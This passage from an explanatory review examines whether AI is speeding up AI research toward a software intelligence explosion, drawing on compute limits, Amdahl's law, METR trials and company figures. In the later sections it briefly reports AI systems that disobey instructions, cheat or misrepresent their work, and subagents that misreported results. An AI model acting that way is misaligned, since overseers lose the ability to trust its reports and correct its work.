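A shortage of compute could hold back progress in a second way, if the best discoveries are worth much less without it. According to a widely used estimate by Ho and colleagues, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which algorithms were responsible.

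The researchers first varied the components of a small model one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements had less than a twofold effect, and their effects overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old design. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total efficiency gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

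The team then compared whole designs at different sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was about 8 times as efficient as its predecessor, the LSTM, at reaching a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a more demanding one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, its advantage grows to about 350 times. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to roughly 3,400, still short of 22,000. The transformer and the better rule, which both depend on scale, account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings.

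This means that algorithmic efficiency can appear to rise steadily without any new inventions. If developers just trained the same design with more compute every year, their models would seem to keep becoming more efficient compared with an LSTM, because the design's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues work out a case in which efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not to grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. This apparent progress would stop if the number of chips stopped growing. It could also have inflated the existing estimates of r.

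Fixed compute could also make such discoveries harder to recognise. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, a way to save memory that researchers tested mainly on small models in 2019. Memory was not a problem for those models, so the benefit was not obvious, but the method later became important in large ones. Josephson's team took three improvements that work at every scale, combined them in a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and got a 3.5-fold gain. The team estimated the gains from discoveries that need scale at 10- to 50-fold or more.

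The exact share of 88% is less certain than the general finding. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the extrapolation to 2023 covers several orders of magnitude of compute. The analysis also stops in 2023, before developers made heavy use of training by trial and error, which has driven much of the progress since. On the other hand, it treats one important design, the mixture of experts, as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later studies in which that gain grows with scale, reaching 7 times in one and 20 times in the other.

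Forethought argues that dependence on scale could count for or against a software intelligence explosion. It lowers the estimate of how fast algorithms would have improved on a fixed stock of chips. But if each increase in compute makes methods useful that were not before, an explosion that starts with today's chips, or with far more, might find many that nobody has explored. This is possible, though there is no way yet to count undiscovered methods. The transformer gives some support to optimism about small experiments, since even in small runs it was several times as efficient as the design it replaced.

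### Work that AI can't do

Both of the limits so far would apply even if AI could do every research task. While it can't, the remaining human work may set the pace. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law to science. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor S, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/S)

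Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90% of the work 100 times faster. That part shrinks from 90 days to 0.9, but the other 10 days remain. The project now takes 10.9 days, so it is only about 9 times faster. If the AI becomes ten times faster again, the overall speedup rises only to 9.9 times. At the original AI speed, automating 95% of the work would make the project almost 17 times faster, and automating 99% would make it about 50 times faster.

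Once AI is fast, then, taking over more kinds of work matters much more than getting even faster. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), a software intelligence explosion requires both kinds of improvement to be fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. The book chapter *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* adds a third factor, the strength of the bottlenecks. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest kind of bottleneck, where a project needs all of the slow work. Researchers could often replace some of that work, for example by running many cheap automated tests instead of having an expert choose which one to run.

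A similar limit applies to the parts of an AI system. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that splits its compute between two necessary processes. If each uses half the compute and AI can improve only one, the system can at most become twice as efficient. The result would be a "growth spurt" that stalls until AI can improve the other process too. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and less with new designs, which take many resources to check. This limit is serious if Gundlach and colleagues are right that a new design brought most of the past gains.

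The share of work left to humans is not fixed, however, because each generation of AI can take over tasks that the last one couldn't. This raises the ceiling on progress before progress reaches it. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical model by Davidson and others in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. That result does not cover automating software research alone, and there are no good data on which tasks will resist automation longest. Even a temporary ceiling would leave room for a great deal of progress.

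### Steps that take time

More chips and researchers can't always speed up a process. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, and a developer can't learn everything about a new model until its run is over. Training is a large part of the time the loop takes to produce each new generation of models.

Developers can avoid long training runs in two ways. They can keep improving a model they already have, through further training on particular skills or better software tools around it, without repeating the first and longest stage of training. They can also use gains in training efficiency to save time. If a new method needs a tenth of the compute, the same chips can reach the old level of ability in roughly a tenth of the time, but the developer gives up using that gain to train a more capable model. Nobody knows how far either way of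 avoiding long runs could go.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues more generally that more researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. A factory that doubles all its inputs can at least double its output. Research has no such guarantee, because a second copy of the same blueprint is worth almost nothing.

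Standard growth models use λ to account for some duplicated effort, but still assume that a large enough workforce can make progress at any speed. Trammell's counterexample is a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers work on it, the factory will not be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once, but someone has to build it first.

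Trammell calls tools of this kind *parallelization technology*. At any moment, these tools limit how many researchers can usefully work at once, and any beyond that limit add nothing. What happens after full automation then depends on how fast the limit rises.

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard result still holds.
- If it rises more slowly, but fast enough, there is still an explosion, though it takes longer.
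- If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely.

With the values from the earlier worked example (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), growth accelerates if the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises by more than about 65% each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. Returns to research effort above 1 are therefore still necessary for a software intelligence explosion, but no longer sufficient.

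Trammell sees two sources of the limit in AI research. Many computations within an experiment have to wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments but don't make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to coordinate, by making plans that don't overlap and learning from each other's results. They can't avoid the limit by trying everything at once, because even if each parameter could take only two values, a model with ten trillion parameters would have more possible settings than today's technology could store in a structure as large as the observable universe.

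AI researchers should be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the others know, without years of education, and they can share code and experimental records. Trammell expects this to bring a large one-time jump in the limit. Developers may also be able to vary the copies so that they share fewer blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. AI can also become more intelligent, which could speed up research without adding more researchers.

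Researchers have barely studied how quickly the limit would rise. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. Repeating this with better coordination tools would show how much those tools raise the point where extra agents stop helping.

### Data

Models learn from examples, and developers have already used much of what people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress. Human experts can also provide demonstrations, but once a system is better than any person at a task, they may struggle to produce examples it can learn from.

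Better algorithms relieve some of the data shortage. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. The researcher Beren Millidge argues instead that most algorithmic progress comes from improvements in the data, such as removing poor text from the training material. Cunningham and colleagues discuss both views and think that such filtering is probably a one-time gain. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand.

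In mathematics and programming, developers have found a substitute for human examples. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeed, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. The supply of training data then depends on having enough problems, a reliable way to check the answers, and enough compute for all the attempts. AI systems could also help create the problems, which would make data part of the loop.

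Much of AI research suits this method. An agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version is faster. In biology, checking an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment, and in many other fields people disagree about what counts as a good answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. Narrow abilities are enough to keep the loop going. Progress could become faster and faster in software and mathematics while remaining slow in other fields for lack of data, unless the narrow systems found a way to learn from far fewer examples.

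## How much has AI already sped up AI research?

AI can do much of a laboratory's work without making its researchers much faster, and even when they do get much faster, AI progress can speed up by less. The share of work done by AI is the easiest of these for companies to measure, but it is the least useful for judging whether the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, is accelerating.

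### What the companies count

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most figures. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26%. Anthropic also reported that its engineers were each merging about eight times as much code into its shared programs as they had before coding agents.

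OpenAI and Google have mostly described how they use AI. OpenAI reports that nearly every part of the company uses it, and that agents that can run code help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Google reports using AI to varying degrees in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas. In July 2026 OpenAI also advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page system card, the technical document that accompanies a release.

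The share of code that AI writes doesn't determine how fast research goes. If AI writes 80 of every 100 lines that engineers would otherwise have written, and the engineers spend the time saved checking those lines, output may not change. The 26% figure is more informative because it counts finished work. If AI did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, Amdahl's law implies that research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35 times, as fast. The real gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller if the work it finishes alone is the least important.

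Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly share, including the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the share of technical advances that AI produces. Either would be a better measure of how much AI has sped up research than lines of code.

### From code to research

Researchers who produce eight times as much code don't necessarily produce eight times as much research, because coding is only part of their work. Thomas Kwa calculated the possible effect in a note that METR (2026) published in July. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between code and their other work is 1, research output rises with the square root of the amount of code. Eight times the code would then give 2.83 times the research. If coding had taken only a quarter of their time, the same method would give 1.68 times.

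If the elasticity were zero, so that every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding would only let researchers double the time they spend on everything else, and they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that code can partly replace other work or that much of the new code is of little use. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and concludes that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, though others at METR disagree.

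The assumption about quality is the weak point. An agent that writes ten lines where a person would write five doubles the line count without adding anything. Easier coding also encourages people to build things they would not have bothered with before. One reader of Kwa's note described testing more product ideas at lower cost but finding good ones about as often as before.

### Self-reports and a randomised trial

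Researchers can estimate their own gains instead of counting lines of code. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent claimed to do tasks three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use it to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but adds little value to the project.

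Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly people judge such gains, reported the smallest gains. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

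Anthropic's internal surveys have had similar problems. METR (2026) judged one that the company used in its February 2026 risk report to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic later reported that its staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos. Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered a true fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would be worth as much to the company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

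METR had good reason to distrust self-reports after a randomised trial it ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers thought AI had sped them up, and their estimates were too favourable by about 40 percentage points on average.

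That result comes from tools now nearly two years old. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a small slowdown.

METR considers even these results unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to join. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined did not submit tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were often the ones where AI would have helped most. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. The first trial is still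 a reason to be cautious about self-reports, but it can't be used to estimate how much today's agents help.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete without help. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a ten-hour horizon therefore has about a 50% chance of completing a task that takes people ten hours, and it may finish in far less time.

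METR's original results showed the time horizons of the best models doubling every four months, an eightfold increase each year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the abilities that matter for AI research were still improving fast but getting harder to measure.

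Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. In early 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them, and that the best models could already do nearly everything in the set. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks to address these problems.

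A long horizon also does not necessarily speed up a laboratory by the same factor. Someone has to define a day-long task clearly enough to hand over and, at a 50% success rate, find out which results are wrong. Many research tasks are hard to define or check, including some in the November tests, which Newsroom America describes. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

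### The pace of progress at Anthropic

If AI is speeding up research, new models should improve faster than they used to. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Anthropic combines benchmark scores into a single index of ability. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

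The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternative analyses of the scores that METR tried. It falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included, which may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. If that share applied to the whole increase, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, or 1.3 times on the estimate for all developers. These figures may be a little high for the year as a whole, because METR thinks other factors influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

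Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Without the scores of internal models, progress could look steady except for a single jump at Claude Mythos, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic's public statements had also been more cautious than its private ones. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it called a higher figure plausible (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a warning threshold if AI plausibly caused it. In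 a review of the report, METR (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

1. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms. If each contributed half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. If algorithms contributed two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 times, partly because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.
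2. Better algorithms come from experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and the elasticity between them is 1, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the calculated figure. This is weak evidence for the calculation, since self-reports have been badly wrong before and the result depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured well. If researchers can substitute labour for scarce experiments more easily than Cotra assumes, a smaller gain in labour would be enough to double the pace of improvement. But the calculation explains how staff could feel ten times faster while the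 company's models improve only twice as fast.

All of these scores come from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found faster improvement on three measures of ability, but those measures mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

### Research questions without a checkable answer

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on the kind of research that benchmarks leave out. Their method, *shadow evaluation*, gives an agent the central question of a paper that isn't yet public, so the agent can't find the answer online. The paper's authors then grade the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that a language model can take on and how to control them. The other was about detecting when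 a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike the data it learned from.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to run the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the personas paper a 2 and the other a 1. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated the chance of at least a "weak accept", and their median estimate was 30%.

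The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the authors' own early ideas, but they abandoned these after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out all six approaches it considered within 14 hours, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

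Feedback from AI reviewers did not help the agents much, though it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but both agents narrowed their claims and added caveats rather than starting again. Both had used less than half of their model budget by the end, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

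The agents' engineering was much better than their research. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven co-authors who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents also reported failed hypotheses honestly and supplied code to reproduce their results. Subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, misreported results in five cases, but the main agent caught the error each time.

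Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them and had themselves already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the study's leaders also disclose that they are known for thinking runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. These biases probably didn't decide the verdicts, because the AI reviewers also rejected the papers, although less harshly. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and most of the same faults appeared. That agent made the opposite mistake with its budget, spending nearly all of it in just over two days.

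Stronger models have appeared since, but nobody has published a repeat with them. METR's November tests suggest that poor judgement is still a problem, since designing a useful evaluation also requires deciding what is worth finding out. AI systems also have weaknesses in work with clearer goals. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent what they have done, and that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

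AI systems have also had some successes in research. They have found better solutions than people to one AI safety research problem, where a program could score the results. In some situations, they also predict more accurately than people which research ideas will work. An automated system wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, but its developers had submitted three papers and the other two did not pass. Acceptance also depends partly on who reviews a paper. When NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

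AI may not need to do open-ended research well to speed up progress. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on such research and how much consists of improving results on well-defined measures, which agents already do well. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that a lot of progress can happen while people still choose the direction. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, even though Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" that such contributions might come soon.

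## Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Anthropic's models have recently improved about twice as fast as before, but the company was also adding staff and chips. The loop sustains itself only if progress would keep speeding up without these additions. Researchers' estimates of this differ widely, mostly because of a few inputs that nobody has measured well.

### Estimates from past progress

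If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, progress would accelerate as long as the returns to research effort, r, stayed above 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from historical data in three fields of AI research. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort, which they measured by counting the different authors who had published in each field. For example, if software became ten times as efficient while the number of authors tripled, efficiency would have doubled 3.3 times and effort 1.6 times, so r would be about 2.1.

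Their central estimates are all above 1, ranging from 1.2 to 1.9, with computer vision at 1.26 and language models at 1.89. But Chan and colleagues list wide 90% intervals of 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for the third field. Only the interval for language models excludes values below 1, at which the loop would fade. Tadepalli compares these with other published estimates, including one of 0.83 for computer chess.

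Measuring research effort by counting authors can bias the estimate of r in either direction. If a field gets many of its ideas from neighbouring fields that are growing faster, true research effort has grown faster than the count suggests, and the estimate is too high. If the neighbouring fields are growing more slowly, the estimate is too low.

The growth of compute is a bigger problem, because an estimate based on the number of authors includes gains that came from extra chips. If total research effort, including compute, tripled every time the number of authors doubled, the estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 1.2, and the one for computer vision from 1.26 to 0.8. Nobody knows the right correction, but it would lower r for a loop that runs on a fixed supply of chips.

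Chan and colleagues also give reasons why r might be higher. Most estimates leave out improvements in the later stages of training and in the tools around a model. Better AI might also do research that no number of weaker systems could do, and counting researchers would not measure that difference. Ho and Whitfill say experts disagree mainly because the evidence is so weak.

### A threshold of 15%

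AI does not yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partly automated loop is strong enough to sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 are one point apart on the index. The loop's strength is the product of three elasticities.

- The return to research is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
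- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the percentage by which each extra point raises research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

Progress accelerates by itself if the product is above 1. With a return to research of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles just to keep the growth rate steady. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so those points together have to double research effort. Each point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about 1.

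To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released with its first coding agent in February 2025. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to about 9% per point, well short of 15%.

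The calculation deliberately uses a fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. It also mixes two models, since the engineers were describing their work with Claude Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress a great deal. At 9% per point, the product of the three elasticities is 0.56. Each extra doubling of efficiency then leads to enough extra research to produce another 0.56 of a doubling, which leads to another 0.32, and so on, for a total of 2.3 doublings including the first. As long as staff and compute keep growing, algorithms could eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help. The recent acceleration at Anthropic is therefore not evidence that the loop has crossed the threshold.

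The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms are improving. The table applies the same formula to the range of estimates Cunningham and colleagues collected, assuming research effort triples each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% |
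| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

The two lowest figures are estimates by Gundlach and colleagues for small and frontier-sized models. The highest is a 2026 estimate that covers every stage of building a model. If it is right, a gain of 9% per point would be enough to sustain the loop.

However, research effort may also be growing much faster than before. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this growth out because they did not know how much of the research budget went to running the agents. If the share were a tenth, and the growth continued for a year while algorithmic efficiency only tripled, the threshold would rise above 25%.

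The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the latest gains may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise as AI improves, just as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Anthropic staff now informally put their gain at about 12 times, up from four. If both self-reports were accurate and the whole gain went into research effort, this tripling would meet the 15% threshold, provided capability rose by no more than about seven points between the two reports. Chan and colleagues, using the same model, think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

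### Doing more tasks, and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to models that treat research effort as a single quantity. In such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. AI can improve in capability, by taking on a larger share of the tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work with the same compute on tasks it can already do.

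A software intelligence explosion needs returns above 1 in both efficiency and capability, meaning that each doubling of research effort has to more than double each of them. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow everything else down. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so AI supplies no more labour in total than before.

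Tadepalli estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. Dividing the yearly doublings in efficiency by the yearly doublings in staff gives a return of 1.07, just above the threshold.

The return for capability is harder to estimate, because no public list shows which research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead.

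1. The time horizons of the best models have doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. METR has timed people on 96 of the longer tasks in its set. From these, Tadepalli estimates how working time is divided between shorter and longer tasks. Each doubling of the time horizon then lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people.
3. Only 46% of the growth in time horizons counts, because the rest came from larger training runs, which would not be possible with fixed compute.
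4. Tadepalli assumes that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, so cheap AI work can partly make up for scarce human work.

The resulting return is 3.45, which means each doubling of research effort would raise the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. This leaves a wide margin, but the second step relies on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. If Tadepalli had used all the tasks longer than one hour, the return would have been about 1.4. Setting the elasticity to zero would have a similar effect, and both changes together would lower the return to about 0.5.

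Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from ranges that span the published evidence. In 49% of them, both returns were above 1 and a software intelligence explosion followed. In 37%, only the capability return was above 1, in 7% only the efficiency return was, and in the remaining 7% neither was. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A firmer result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations.

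The growth rate of efficiency is also the largest source of uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

Tadepalli's efficiency figure combines four estimates. Dividing each by the growth in staff gives a separate return:

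| Evidence on efficiency | Return |
|---|---|
| Falling cost of reaching a fixed score on science questions, excluding cheaper hardware | 1.36 |
| Falling compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 1.15 |
| The same for image recognition | 1.07 |
| The part of language-model progress that does not depend on scale | 0.10 |

Three of the four values are slightly above 1 and the fourth is close to zero. So the outcome depends on whether developers could keep finding large efficiency gains without larger training runs. If they could not, the loop would fade no matter how many tasks AI learned to do.

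Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which makes an explosion look more likely. Counting that compute as part of research effort would reduce the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8. Other simplifications make an explosion look less likely. The model treats AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely more efficient, and AI never takes over all the research.

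This result is compatible with the 9% estimate because Tadepalli asks where current trends lead as AI takes over more of the work. A loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could still lead to an explosion later.

### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On the figures of 9% and 15%, it would need to be only about 1.8 times stronger. Naam bases his estimate on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, so the two estimates differ because their inputs differ.

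Two assumptions can explain a gap of this size. One is how much AI has raised productivity. The typical gain in METR's survey of technical workers was only 1.4 to 2 times. The other is how much a gain in human productivity raises total research effort, which also depends on compute. The 9% estimate assumes that research effort rises as much as productivity, though Cunningham and colleagues note that the true effect is smaller. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6.

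The table shows how many times stronger the loop would have to be under each combination, with the gain spread over the same 16 points.

| Gain in productivity | Gain counts in full | Labour has a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| 2 times | 3.6 | 11 |
| 1.4 times | 7.3 | 22 |

The model therefore gives a figure in Naam's range if labour has a weight of one third and the gain is two to four times, or if the gain counts in full but is only about 1.3 to 1.6 times. Either set of assumptions is at least as plausible as the generous one behind the 9%, so Naam's estimate reasonably describes the average since early 2025. Faster algorithmic progress would narrow the gap, though. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, every number in the table falls by about half.

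Naam also argued in September that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment of Anthropic, published in November, has weakened that argument, though the assessment may deserve some caution. Salvaggio points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that Anthropic commissioned it and was about to go public.

Naam's later *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) examines how well AI handles real work by comparing time horizons projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as those observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

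A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's result, which uses only the growth rate of time horizons. But Naam finds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. The capability return of 3.45 would fall below 1 if horizons on real research tasks grew less than about 30% as fast as METR's. A few months of data from one company can't show that they are growing that slowly, but the data make the 3.45 estimate seem less certain.

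Naam still expects AI to progress incredibly fast by the standards of almost any other technology, and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

### When might AI take over AI research?

The AI Futures Project published an influential forecast, the scenario *AI 2027*, in 2025. Tadepalli cites the group as an example of experts who expect AI research to be close to fully automated within a few years. According to Naam, the scenario projects that by 2027 AI will complete tasks that would take people years. Naam calculates that its projected time horizons are more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have observed in their own work.

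The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel adopted a similar view within three months. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

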